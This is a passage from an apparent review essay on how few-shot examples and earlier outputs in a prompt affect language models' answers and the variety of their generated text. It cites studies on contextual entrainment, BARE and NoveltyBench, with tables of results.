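Examples could limit a model's answers even if the model infers nothing about the task. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting the random word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. The tokens they tested usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in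 the prompt could multiply that by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models, including the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Unlike the copying that induction heads do, entrainment can occur even when the current token hasn't appeared earlier, and it depends partly on meaning. A false statement such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than a true one raised the probability of "Asia". Niu and colleagues traced the effect to 3 to 10% of the attention heads, and disabling those heads greatly reduced it.

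Entrainment could narrow a set of answers considerably. Suppose that, without examples, a model asked to name a country would give each of three countries 1% of the time. If the examples mention all three, multiplying their combined odds by 10 would raise their share of the answers from 3% to 24%, and multiplying by 100 would raise it to 76%. The effect on plausible answers may be smaller, since the measured factors come from tokens that were very unlikely to begin with.

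An example can usefully narrow the answers a model tries. Without an example, Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a statement that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures the effect on whole sentences. When a model reads "Paris is part of France" and is then asked which country Tokyo is in, it becomes more likely to reply with the Paris sentence. The table shows the average rise in log-probability per token, where a rise of 2.1 makes a token about eight times as likely. It also shows accuracy on such questions with and without a true but irrelevant sentence in the prompt.

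| Model | Rise in log-probability | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 2.42 | 57% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 2.32 | 81% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.11 | 79% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 2.14 | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 1.67 | 67% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 1.48 | 81% | 81% |

Instruction tuning left the model's pull toward earlier text almost unchanged but made it much less likely to spoil the answer. The measure of this pull probably also includes ordinary copying, because each token's probability assumes that the reply has followed the sentence so far. Once the reply reads "Paris is part of", an induction head can supply "France".

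Putting an opinion in the prompt made models more likely to repeat it, but this effect was weaker in larger models. In Qwen3, the opinion's log-probability rose by 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters and by 3.35 at 32 billion. The opinion also raised the probability of other statements that were not in the prompt, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models pick up the topic and style of what they read. If so, a large model might copy fewer phrases from its examples but still stay close to their subject, which a count of repeated words would miss.

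### Variety in generated text

Variety matters to developers who use a model to write training data, because a model learns little from a thousand near-identical math problems. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B three examples of a kind of text and sampled 500 or 1,000 new items. They measured the average similarity in meaning between pairs of items, so lower numbers mean more variety.

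| Generated text | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.162 | 0.256 |
| School math problems | 0.313 | 0.421 |
| Coding questions | 0.468 | 0.389 |

The base model's outputs were more varied on three of the four tasks, even though the researchers sampled it at a lower temperature. Its 500 newsgroup posts covered 19 of 20 newsgroups, while the tuned model's covered 14. The coding questions were the exception because the base model kept repeating phrases from the examples, so base models can also follow examples too closely.

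Every prompt in this comparison had three examples, so the results can't show whether the examples narrowed the tuned model's output. Post-training generally reduces diversity, so the output may have been just as narrow without them.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with new examples chosen at random for each request. Compared with ordinary sampling, similarity fell from 0.574 to 0.511 for emails but rose from 0.427 to 0.463 for math problems. If a fixed set of examples had been the main limit on GPT-4o, changing the set should have lowered similarity for both.

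In the paper's method, a base model writes a first draft and a tuned model corrects it. The corrections hardly changed how similar the items were to one another, so a tuned model can preserve variety it did not produce itself. A small Llama model scored 29.8% on GSM8K after training on the corrected problems, compared with 17.8% after training on problems the tuned model had written alone and 21.8% with no such training.

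Earlier outputs in the prompt can also widen a model's range if the user asks for something else. In *NoveltyBench*, tuned models that answered the same request ten times independently often gave fewer than three distinct answers, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. When the researchers kept each answer in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave eight answers about as varied as those of eight people who had each answered once. A system prompt that asked for unique answers without showing the earlier ones helped only slightly, so seeing those answers made a difference. The people were all from one institution, and Zhang and colleagues regard their variety as a lower bound for people in general.

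Like few-shot examples, these earlier answers are finished outputs placed in the prompt. Entrainment should make the model more likely to repeat their words, but the request for something different evidently has a stronger effect. Such requests may work less well for long runs of similar items. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for math problems unlike its previous ones, similarity fell only from 0.427 to 0.398.

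A full comparison would sample many outputs from a base model and its tuned version, with and without examples, and count the distinct answers and methods among the valid outputs. None of these studies does all of this. The test by Sorensen and colleagues comes closest. In it, adding three examples to a task description widened the tuned models' range of valid answers, but the tasks, such as naming car brands, involve no choice of method.

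A test of methods could use problems that can be solved in several known ways. One prompt would contain three examples solved the same way, another would show the same three problems solved in three different ways, and a third would have no examples. If the tuned model stops using some methods only when the examples are uniform, those examples are limiting it. Telling the model that any method is acceptable should then bring the missing methods back, but would not help a model that never had them.
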